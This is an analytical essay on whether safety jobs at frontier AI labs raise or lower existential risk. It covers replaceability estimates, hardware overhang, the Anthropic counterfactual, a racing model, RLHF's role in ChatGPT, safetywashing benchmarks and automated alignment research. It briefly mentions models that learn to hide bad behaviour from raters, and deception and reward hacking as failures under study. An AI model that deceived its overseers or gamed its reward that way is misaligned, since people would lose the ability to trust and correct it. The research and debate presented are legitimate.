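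By Expert 3's numbers, if work on the slow problem begins only now and AGI is less than 10 years away, researchers will fail whether or not one more person joins a lab. They would need a long delay to succeed. The argument therefore supports capability restraint more strongly than it supports turning down a particular safety job.

### Three claims of different strength

Critics of lab jobs agree with one another less than it sometimes seems. The strongest claim is that all work at a frontier lab does harm, whatever its purpose. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to AI development, comes closest to this view. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, she called him a "sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* described a similar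 complaint about people who give AI a double-digit chance of killing everyone and still take a salary from a lab. These are moral judgements, and they could be right even if Carlsmith's work turns out to lower the risk.

PauseAI US gives its volunteers a more careful line. Rogero, who attended its conference in Washington, reports in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that the group refuses to work with labs because it considers insiders too vulnerable to industry capture. It does "cautiously support some technical safety work". Rogero's understanding is that the group worries partly because safety researchers depend on the labs for compute and model access, which could also affect researchers who aren't employees.

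Ellen makes the narrower claim that technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic itself adds more danger than it removes, in expectation. This claim contradicts the case for safety jobs most directly.

Rogero's advice to job applicants is as sweeping as Elmore's position, but most of what he says about safety research is milder than Ellen's view. He mainly thinks safety research is too weak to offset everything else a lab does. In the comments on his conference report, he said he supports many forms of alignment work. He thinks research into the inner workings of models is probably worth doing even if some of it helps labs train smarter models. He objects to work that is called safety research but mostly advances capabilities, such as attempts to automate AI research, and compares it to a cup of medicine that is mostly poison. His critic there replied that the problem with such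 projects is that they are bad alignment research, and that people worried about AI can slow it only a little by leaving the field.

In a comment before his essay, Rogero conceded that having a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major labs might be useful, mainly so that one of them could raise the alarm. He didn't think this justified another researcher joining Anthropic.

Rogero's milder claim doesn't establish that safety jobs increase existential risk, since a researcher can lower the risk slightly at a lab that raises it. That leaves his objection that the same person could do more elsewhere. Someone can also be very pessimistic about the AI race and still approve of safety jobs. One respondent, Expert 9, called people who speed up "friendly" labs "extremely irresponsible", but thought that alignment teams at some heavily criticised organisations probably do helpful work.

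The critics' case is also mostly about technical research. Ellen's view of lab lobbyists is an inference from how technology companies usually behave. Rogero doesn't discuss the people who write a lab's safety rules, though his doubts about steering a lab from within would apply to them. Neither his essay nor Ellen's post discusses the security staff who guard the model weights, and it would be hard to argue that a lab is safer if its weights are stolen.

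## What would happen without the employee, or without the lab

If someone turns down a safety job, the lab may hire the next candidate, leave the post empty or spend the money on something else. Much of the disagreement about lab jobs comes from different guesses about which of these would happen.

### One job in invented numbers

A simple account of one job's effect looks like this:

change in risk = (risk added by acceleration − risk removed by the safety work) × (share of the work nobody else would have done)

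A positive result means the job raises the risk. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a lab's 5,000 technical staff together make dangerously capable systems arrive 180 days sooner, and each year sooner adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe. Together, the staff then add about 1 point. If every employee contributes equally, each makes the systems arrive about 52 minutes sooner and adds about 0.0002 points.

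Suppose also that 500 of these people work on safety and together remove 1 point of risk. Each then removes 0.002 points on average, ten times the 0.0002 points she adds. If nobody else would have done any of her work, taking the job lowers the risk by 0.0018 points.

The safety jobs would increase risk overall if the work achieved much less. If the 500 safety staff speed up AI as much as other staff do, together they add about 0.1 points of risk, so their safety work has to remove at least that much to offset it. This threshold depends on the other guesses. If losing a year adds 10 points of risk instead of 2, the threshold rises to about 0.5 points. With the original 2 points, it falls to 0.02 if the safety staff speed up AI only a fifth as much as their colleagues.

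Remmelt Ellen thinks the 500 remove almost no risk, and that the money and goodwill the lab gains from looking careful add to it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of the 500's work removes more risk than it adds.

Dividing by headcount is crude, because the tenth safety researcher at a lab probably achieves more than the five-hundredth. The formula also leaves out what the applicant would do otherwise. If she could lower existential risk by 0.003 points at a government institute, the lab job would be the worse choice even though it also lowers the risk.

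### The next candidate

Suppose an equally good person would have done 80% of her work. Then only a fifth of the effect is hers, and the reduction in risk falls from 0.0018 to 0.00036 points. The harm from a harmful job shrinks in the same proportion. As long as the replacement would have done the same things, replaceability doesn't change whether a job is useful or harmful, only how much it matters.

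Whether taking a job raises or lowers existential risk can depend on who the lab would otherwise hire. Suppose a job adds 0.0002 points of risk and a careful employee can remove 0.0001. The job is harmful on balance, but if the lab would otherwise hire somebody who removes nothing, the careful employee lowers the risk by 0.0001 points when she takes it. Now suppose she is also a much better engineer, so her work adds 0.0004 points instead of 0.0002. She then raises the risk more than the careless candidate would have. Joe Rogero accuses applicants of overlooking this possibility.

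The next candidate may also be better than the applicant. If he would remove 0.003 points of risk in the original safety job and she would remove 0.002, the risk is 0.001 points higher when she gets the job instead of him. She therefore has reason to care how good the lab's other applicants are, although she will rarely know.

80,000 Hours advises people not to use replaceability as an excuse for harmful work. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than whoever the lab would have hired next, and doing harmful work better does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people, so one more recruit adds to the total amount of work done instead of displacing someone. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also argues that a person who believes the work is harmful has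 good moral reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

The practical part of this argument also favours good safety jobs. If an offer means that somebody would do harmful work better than the next candidate, it also means that they would do useful work better. Many of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends are hard to fill, because they require skill, sometimes years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. A lab that can't find such a person may leave the work undone. Security jobs are the likely exception, because a lab would probably fill those anyway.

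A full comparison would also include what the candidate who doesn't get the job does instead. The world loses less from his rejection than the formula suggests if he does safety research at a nonprofit, and more if he joins another lab to make its models stronger.

### One researcher among thousands

Some people think a single employee speeds up AI too little to worry about. Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' survey compared one newcomer with the 6,000 authors at the NeurIPS conference and pointed out that capabilities work already attracts billions of dollars. The expert expected the influence of someone worried about AI risk on research norms and company decisions to outweigh such a small contribution. Expert 10 also thought an engineer's or researcher's effect on capabilities is usually small and easy to outweigh.

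Expert 8 did not extend the argument to whole labs or large funders, and also relied on the belief that reaching AGI sooner reduces safety only slightly. Someone who thinks each lost year is very dangerous can accept the arithmetic and reject the conclusion. In the invented example, 0.0002 percentage points is one chance in 500,000, which would still mean 16,000 deaths on average if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive. The same reasoning also makes the good that one person does look more important, so what matters is whether the good or the harm is larger.

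NeurIPS is probably the wrong comparison group. Expert 6 was mainly worried about work that removes obstacles to AGI, especially work that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, and thought most academic machine learning didn't do this. If a few hundred people at the leading labs do most of this work, they each contribute, on average, far more than a six-thousandth of the total.

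A few people may contribute even more. Expert 11 imagined an employee whose brilliant idea would bring AGI six months closer, about as much as all 5,000 people in the invented lab achieve together. Expert 11 thought revealing such an idea to the employer would probably do harm, but noted that the employee would have some choice about whether to do so. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the most talented applicants, who are also the ones labs most want.

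How much another employee speeds up a lab also depends on whether it has enough chips, since labs are short of chips as well as talented people. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president had called sharing out the company's AI chips "pain and suffering", and that AI chips were scarce even inside Nvidia, which designs them. If researchers are waiting for chips, one more researcher adds less to the lab's progress, but also gets less safety work done unless that work needs little computing power.

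80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument that one employee adds little to a lab's progress, but is wary of it because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical actions. Although the argument gives an applicant reason not to think she would single-handedly cause a catastrophe by joining a lab, it doesn't show that her safety work would outweigh even a small acceleration of AI development.

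### Whether a delay now means a jump later

The example relied on the assumption that each lost year makes a catastrophe more likely. Some people think that going slower now could be more dangerous because of a "hardware overhang". Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train systems with far more computing power than before. Society then faces in a short time changes that would otherwise have come gradually, and researchers have less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

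Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to support building AGI early. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in its first years, recalled that it was a common motivation there. He thought in hindsight that the effect was real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the additional work the AI safety community would have done directly if progress had been slower five years earlier.

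Ellen replied in 2025 that demand from labs leads manufacturers to make more chips than they otherwise would. When OpenAI needed more computing power, Microsoft built data centres and bought more chips, and Nvidia increased production. A lab that hurries to use existing hardware therefore increases the amount available later. He also pointed out that someone racing recklessly could offer the same justification, and that Altman had sought huge investments in new chip factories. 80,000 Hours agrees that Altman's chip ventures cast doubt on his sincerity, but says this doesn't refute the general argument.

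*Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post from August 2023, argues that if governments stopped the largest training runs, companies would have less reason to pay for better chips, new factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Progress would therefore probably not catch up fully after the pause. The post also argues that a hardware backlog does harm only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken only a couple of years anyway, developers would have to use up the backlog within months for the pause to shorten that stretch much.

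A commenter there estimated that a three-year pause could make the next big training run about 32,000 times larger, assuming that chips improve 64-fold, better algorithms multiply this by another 64, and spending doubles every year. The author answered that all three depend partly on demand from the labs. But people also buy Nvidia's chips for video games and to run existing models, and another commenter thought a pause that stopped only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem. So the size of the jump depends heavily on what the pause covers. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly asks whether a single lab that stops its bigger training runs for a while would catch up afterwards or only return to its old rate of progress.

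Historical evidence gives the argument little support. Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no examples, although AI might be the exception.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether hurrying would make progress gradual, since a sudden jump could come even without a pause. Once a lab finishes training a system, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. A system that needed much of the world's computing power might also discover new algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

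If the overhang argument is right, losing a year to faster AI progress does less harm than it seems and might even lower the risk. That would matter most for ordinary lab jobs, which have no safety work to offset the acceleration. A person defending a job that does little except speed up AI progress would need the argument, and would also have to assume that her work doesn't attract money for more chips. A safety job that removes more risk than it adds can be defended without the argument.

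### The world without Anthropic

The same comparison applies to a whole lab, but the effects are larger and it is much harder to describe what would happen without the lab. People argue most about Anthropic, which a group of researchers founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI over disagreements about safety and leadership.

Joe Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one. He expects Anthropic to do an unusual amount of the useful work that labs are well placed to do, such as studying frightening behaviour in its own models and publishing the results. He thinks this work outweighs the company's part in intensifying competition and bringing dangerous systems closer, but he is less sure than he would like to be.

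He also says that this comparison requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers had gone to nonprofits, governments and other labs, the world without Anthropic might be better than it first appears. If most of its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made OpenAI more careful, more capable or both.

The money invested in Anthropic might have gone elsewhere too. Jaan Tallinn, one of its earliest investors, thinks the company would have raised just as much without investors who shared its concern about safety. With chips so scarce, competitors would probably have used many of the chips Anthropic bought. 80,000 Hours notes that one company's progress can speed up the others by giving them ideas and a reason to race, but can also take chips, staff and investment away from them.

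In a 2025 essay, Ellen begins his answer with what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that led to ChatGPT. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen writes that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to go gradually. In 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic published research showing how models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks competitors learned from this research where to invest.

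The people building these models expected somebody else to build them soon if they didn't, but Ellen disputes this. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, but its leaders rejected a proposal to combine the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no Chinese team would have received a billion dollars for a technology with such unclear uses. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If so, a small group's decisions mattered far more than one would expect from the argument that a single researcher among thousands makes little difference.

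Ellen calls his essay a countercase rather than a balanced analysis, and most of his evidence of acceleration concerns OpenAI. The essay weakens the Anthropic founders' claim to have put safety first, but it doesn't show what would have happened from 2021 without Anthropic. The company trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It later competed more openly. In 2023 it let Claude read about 75,000 words at once, more than ChatGPT could, and in 2024 it released the first agent that could operate a web browser. Ellen accepts that neither was a major advance on what already existed, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. One forum commenter guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months, mostly by pushing competitors to respond.

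People who defend Anthropic often assume that somebody will build AGI anyway, so a more careful builder is an improvement. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin rejects this assumption and asks what anyone would gain if Anthropic's system killed everyone slightly before OpenAI's did. To answer him, the company's defenders have to show that its own system is less likely to cause a catastrophe, or that it makes other developers safer.

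Neither Carlsmith nor Ellen can observe what would happen without the employee or the lab. Ellen cites more evidence about particular decisions, while Carlsmith relies mainly on his own judgement. Nobody has produced an estimate precise enough to settle the dispute about Anthropic as a whole.

### What another competitor does to a race

The mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives one reason to worry about adding even a well-meaning lab. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

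If µ is 1, a team with no precautions beats a team with complete precautions, however capable the careful team is. If µ is 10, capability usually decides the race and teams gain much less by cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But lowering safety also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete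 safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

The model covers two other cases: each team may know only its own capability, or all of them may know everyone's. With enmity at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Three teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Three teams, µ = 10 |
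|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 75% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 9.7% | 14.0% |

Adding a third team usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

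"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that the field was close to the case where no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish their models' test scores, which moves the industry towards the case where every team knows how capable all the others are. In that case, adding a competitor raises the risk.

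This counts against founding Anthropic, but less than it appears to. The model gives all teams the same enmity and the same motives, so it can't represent a lab that keeps up its precautions when it would gain by dropping them, or one whose example makes others more careful. The model also leaves out when AGI arrives. Expert 4 in 80,000 Hours' survey suggested that if AGI arrives sooner, fewer developers will be building it at the critical time, in which case acceleration could reduce the number of teams.

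An employee can affect some of the other quantities. Expert 11 thought the risk depends mainly on whether the first few labs to build such systems can deal with each other and the public in good faith, which is similar to having low enmity. As a rough measure, Expert 11 asked how much an employee could honestly reduce one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. By this measure, a 1% reduction would justify even a capabilities job, but a 0.1% reduction might not.

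Safety research can also change the race. In the model, each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Halving that slowdown for every team would have the same effect as doubling µ. With three teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, and with µ and enmity both starting at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 33%. But competitors would need the method too, so a safety researcher would do much more good this way at a lab that lets her publish it.

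## Whether safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities

In the invented example, a safety researcher sped up AI either as much as any colleague or a fifth as much. Those figures are guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones. But one safety method became part of the most successful AI product of its time, and people who knew the work well have argued in detail about how much it sped up AI.

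Safety research can speed up AI directly, by removing an obstacle to building more capable systems, or indirectly, by making existing models useful enough to attract more money. Expert 6 in 80,000 Hours' survey thought aligning a language model makes it more useful but barely improves its understanding of the world, which people in the field generally see as a key driver of the risk. More useful models might lower the risk, since people could use them for alignment research. The expert also warned that capabilities work can encourage others to spend more on training large models, and a safety method that helps sell products could have the same effect.

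### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Critics most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because text often continues that way. To get it to answer, a lab typically pays people to write good answers and trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, workers rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a worker would choose:

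chance that a worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two points. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the lab adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The lab usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the language model might otherwise learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

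Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work and gives its history. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI with. Christiano expected RLHF to run into trouble once AI systems did things people couldn't evaluate. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could start fixing those problems.

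A team under Geoffrey Irving applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members began putting it into OpenAI's products, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

The product work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022. OpenAI had people compare answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters with answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the smaller model's answers. They were judging how well each model did what they had asked, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more or could solve harder problems. But customers also pay for models that do what they ask, and RLHF had achieved this without a larger model.

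OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users two months later.

### A few days or a few months

In his defence, published in January 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to OpenAI's income, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also argued that the more commercially important the method became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it anyway. He expected safety research in general to account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up.

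In a footnote he added later, he made a self-described wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the top 100 people speeding up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top 10. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A few days is roughly a hundred times the 52 minutes that each employee added in the invented example.

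A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. They guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They attributed most of this to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They said the only other lab to have set up the method was Anthropic, which was largely the same people.

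Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anybody could easily talk to it and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had already offered developers the same basic models for almost a year. Christiano also pointed to text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Of the two, OpenAI had used RLHF only for text-davinci-003, and comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement.

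Other commenters disputed this evidence. One had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore shows what the reward model and the last training step added, but leaves out much of what human feedback had already done. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

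Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when they discussed money. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google, which makes $10 billion about 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that estimate. He guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does.

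The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make the method responsible for at least four to eight lost weeks. At the previous section's invented rate of 2 percentage points per lost year, eight weeks would add about 0.3 points of risk. That is a lot for a project that began with a few people, though much less than one might expect from the claim that safety researchers started the AI race.

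Soon afterwards Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, which became notorious for aggressive answers. Another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic, relying on that guess, took the chatbot's behavior as evidence that chatbots needed RLHF to be commercially viable. Someone replied that the problem was bad training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another commenter suggested that RLHF matters more for avoiding terrible answers than for producing good ones. If so, it could determine whether a large company is willing to release a chatbot, even if it hardly improves the average answer.

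Christiano was certain that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, which reduces both the good and the harm his work did. He argued that an early start let researchers move on to the next problem sooner, but he conceded that the next methods had been disappointing. He had expected techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size they needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well until models were larger than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and tried something else in the meantime. He considered this the best argument that his work had little impact. He thought the best argument that it did harm was that people worried about safety had helped train large language models.

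Even if RLHF hardly sped up AI capabilities, it might do harm by hiding problems. A model can learn to avoid whatever looks bad to the people rating it and still behave badly. Expert 8 argued more generally that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of a later risk. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. He also expected that companies without RLHF would use cruder fixes rather than look for deeper solutions.

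Estimates of the harm from RLHF range from days to a couple of months of acceleration, but neither side quantified its benefit to safety. That benefit depends on whether the approach eventually leads to methods that work on systems smarter than people. Someone who thinks it can't has little reason to accept even a few days of acceleration, and Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if it were true.

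### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab can also report safety progress that comes only from using a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how often standard safety tests would allow this.

They first gave each model a capability score. They took 12 tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weights for the 12 tests that make the models differ from one another as much as possible. A model's capability score is the weighted sum:

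capability score = (weight 1 × result on test 1) + … + (weight 12 × result on test 12)

Among the 26 chat models in the study, this number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their result on a safety test, and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using the amount of computation used in training instead of capability, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

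Capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so the researchers took a similar correlation between a safety test and capabilities to mean that the safety test mostly measures capability. They called any correlation under 40% low. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to look safer.

| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
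|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AIs) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that users have disguised | −31.4% | −15.2% |
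| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study mostly tracked capability. These included tests of whether people like a model's answers, so a lab can improve its "alignment" results without making its model any safer than scaling alone would. More capable models scored worse for safety on tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so making models bigger doesn't make them safer in every way.

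These figures are better evidence of safetywashing than of acceleration. Ren and colleagues compared finished models and found that capable ones tend to score well on TruthfulQA, which doesn't imply that correcting a model's misconceptions makes it more capable. Some of the correlation may also have a common cause, since companies that can afford larger models can afford more safety training too. The Brier score, which rates how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated at 95.5% with plain accuracy across chat models. It can therefore be misleading when used to compare many models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may still work for comparing training methods on a single model.

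A low correlation doesn't prove much either, because it shows only that a test measures something other than capability, which could be unimportant. The sample is also small and includes only models available by mid-2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

For somebody considering a safety job, a high correlation is mainly a warning about wasted effort. If the next model will fix a problem just by being larger, a researcher who spends a year on it has removed little risk. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. An applicant therefore can't rely on a team's name and needs to know which problems it works on. By these figures, working on jailbreak resistance was a better choice than working on truthfulness tests.

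### Interpretability, danger tests and security

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, and engineers might use the explanations to design better models. The usual example is the induction head, a mechanism Anthropic's researchers studied in 2022. If a text has mentioned "Harriet Oduya" and the model reaches "Harriet" again, the induction head finds the earlier mention and predicts "Oduya".

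In December 2022 Fu, Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced an architecture called H3. They wanted an alternative that needed less computation than attention, the mechanism today's language models use to compare each word with all the earlier ones. They tested existing alternatives on two small memory exercises, one based on the work on induction heads. The alternatives did badly, so the researchers designed H3 to do better.

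Interpretability did inform a new architecture, H3, but the contribution was modest. The other memory exercise was years older and exposed a similar weakness, so the designers might well have found that weakness without interpretability. H3 alone predicted text slightly worse than a model with attention, and it did better only when its designers kept two attention layers. It influenced later designs, including the better-known Mamba. Leading labs seldom publish the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of this made those models stronger.

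Joe Rogero fears that engineers will use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets, which could speed up AI. A safety test can turn into a capability test. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Labs now use it to advertise their models' scientific ability. Ren and colleagues found a 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and capability, and argued that many methods for supervising stronger AIs are really ways of getting better answers to such questions.

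Tests of weapons knowledge are less useful as targets for a lab that wants a generally smarter model. Their results follow general capability so closely that the lab learns little from them that it couldn't learn from its ordinary tests. The danger is greater when a test measures a skill that a lab can sell. For instance, a test of whether a model can break into computers could help a company build a better tool for security professionals.

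Security work is the least likely to speed up capabilities. Guarding a model's weights doesn't make the model smarter, and it stops competitors from catching up by stealing them, which should slow the field slightly. But security work could still bring a dangerous system closer, because a lab's safety framework may require better security before the lab trains or releases a more capable model. Providing that security lets the lab go ahead, and whether this is harmful depends on whether the lab would actually have waited without it.

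### Automating alignment research

Since the spring of 2026, the question has applied to AI systems that do safety research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. A month later, in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a much weaker one as its teacher. Scores ranged from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system, the improvement was not statistically significant.

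*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, reports the largest test so far. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tried them out. Each run lasted up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five safety tests, but not the test questions, and could read about one another's results.

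The agents improved the target models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had no information about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better in almost every comparison.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, spending at most eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

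The humans were at a serious disadvantage because they got one attempt and never saw its score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Anthropic says in its summary that on deception Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

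Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a lab would want. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result applies only to the ten failures, and they did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

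These results are relevant to the problem Ren and colleagues raised because safety scores improved while the model stayed the same size. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and about three quarters of their methods used the target model's own answers as training material. But the experiment can't show whether safety and capability are separable, because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but would have accepted one that made it better.

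### Whether capabilities work gains as much

The procedure is not specific to safety. An agent suggests a way to train a model, tries it, checks the score and tries again. If the deception test were replaced with a mathematics test, the same program would search for ways to make models better at mathematics. The April experiment was close to this, since its score measured how well a strong model did on ordinary chat, mathematics and coding tasks. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the August results as a step towards AI that improves itself, although all ten targets were safety failures.

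There are reasons to expect capabilities work to gain more. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that capabilities researchers can usually measure the result they want. They train a model, test it, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

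Chen and colleagues expect a similar imbalance. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and others are so rare or new that no test for them exists. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

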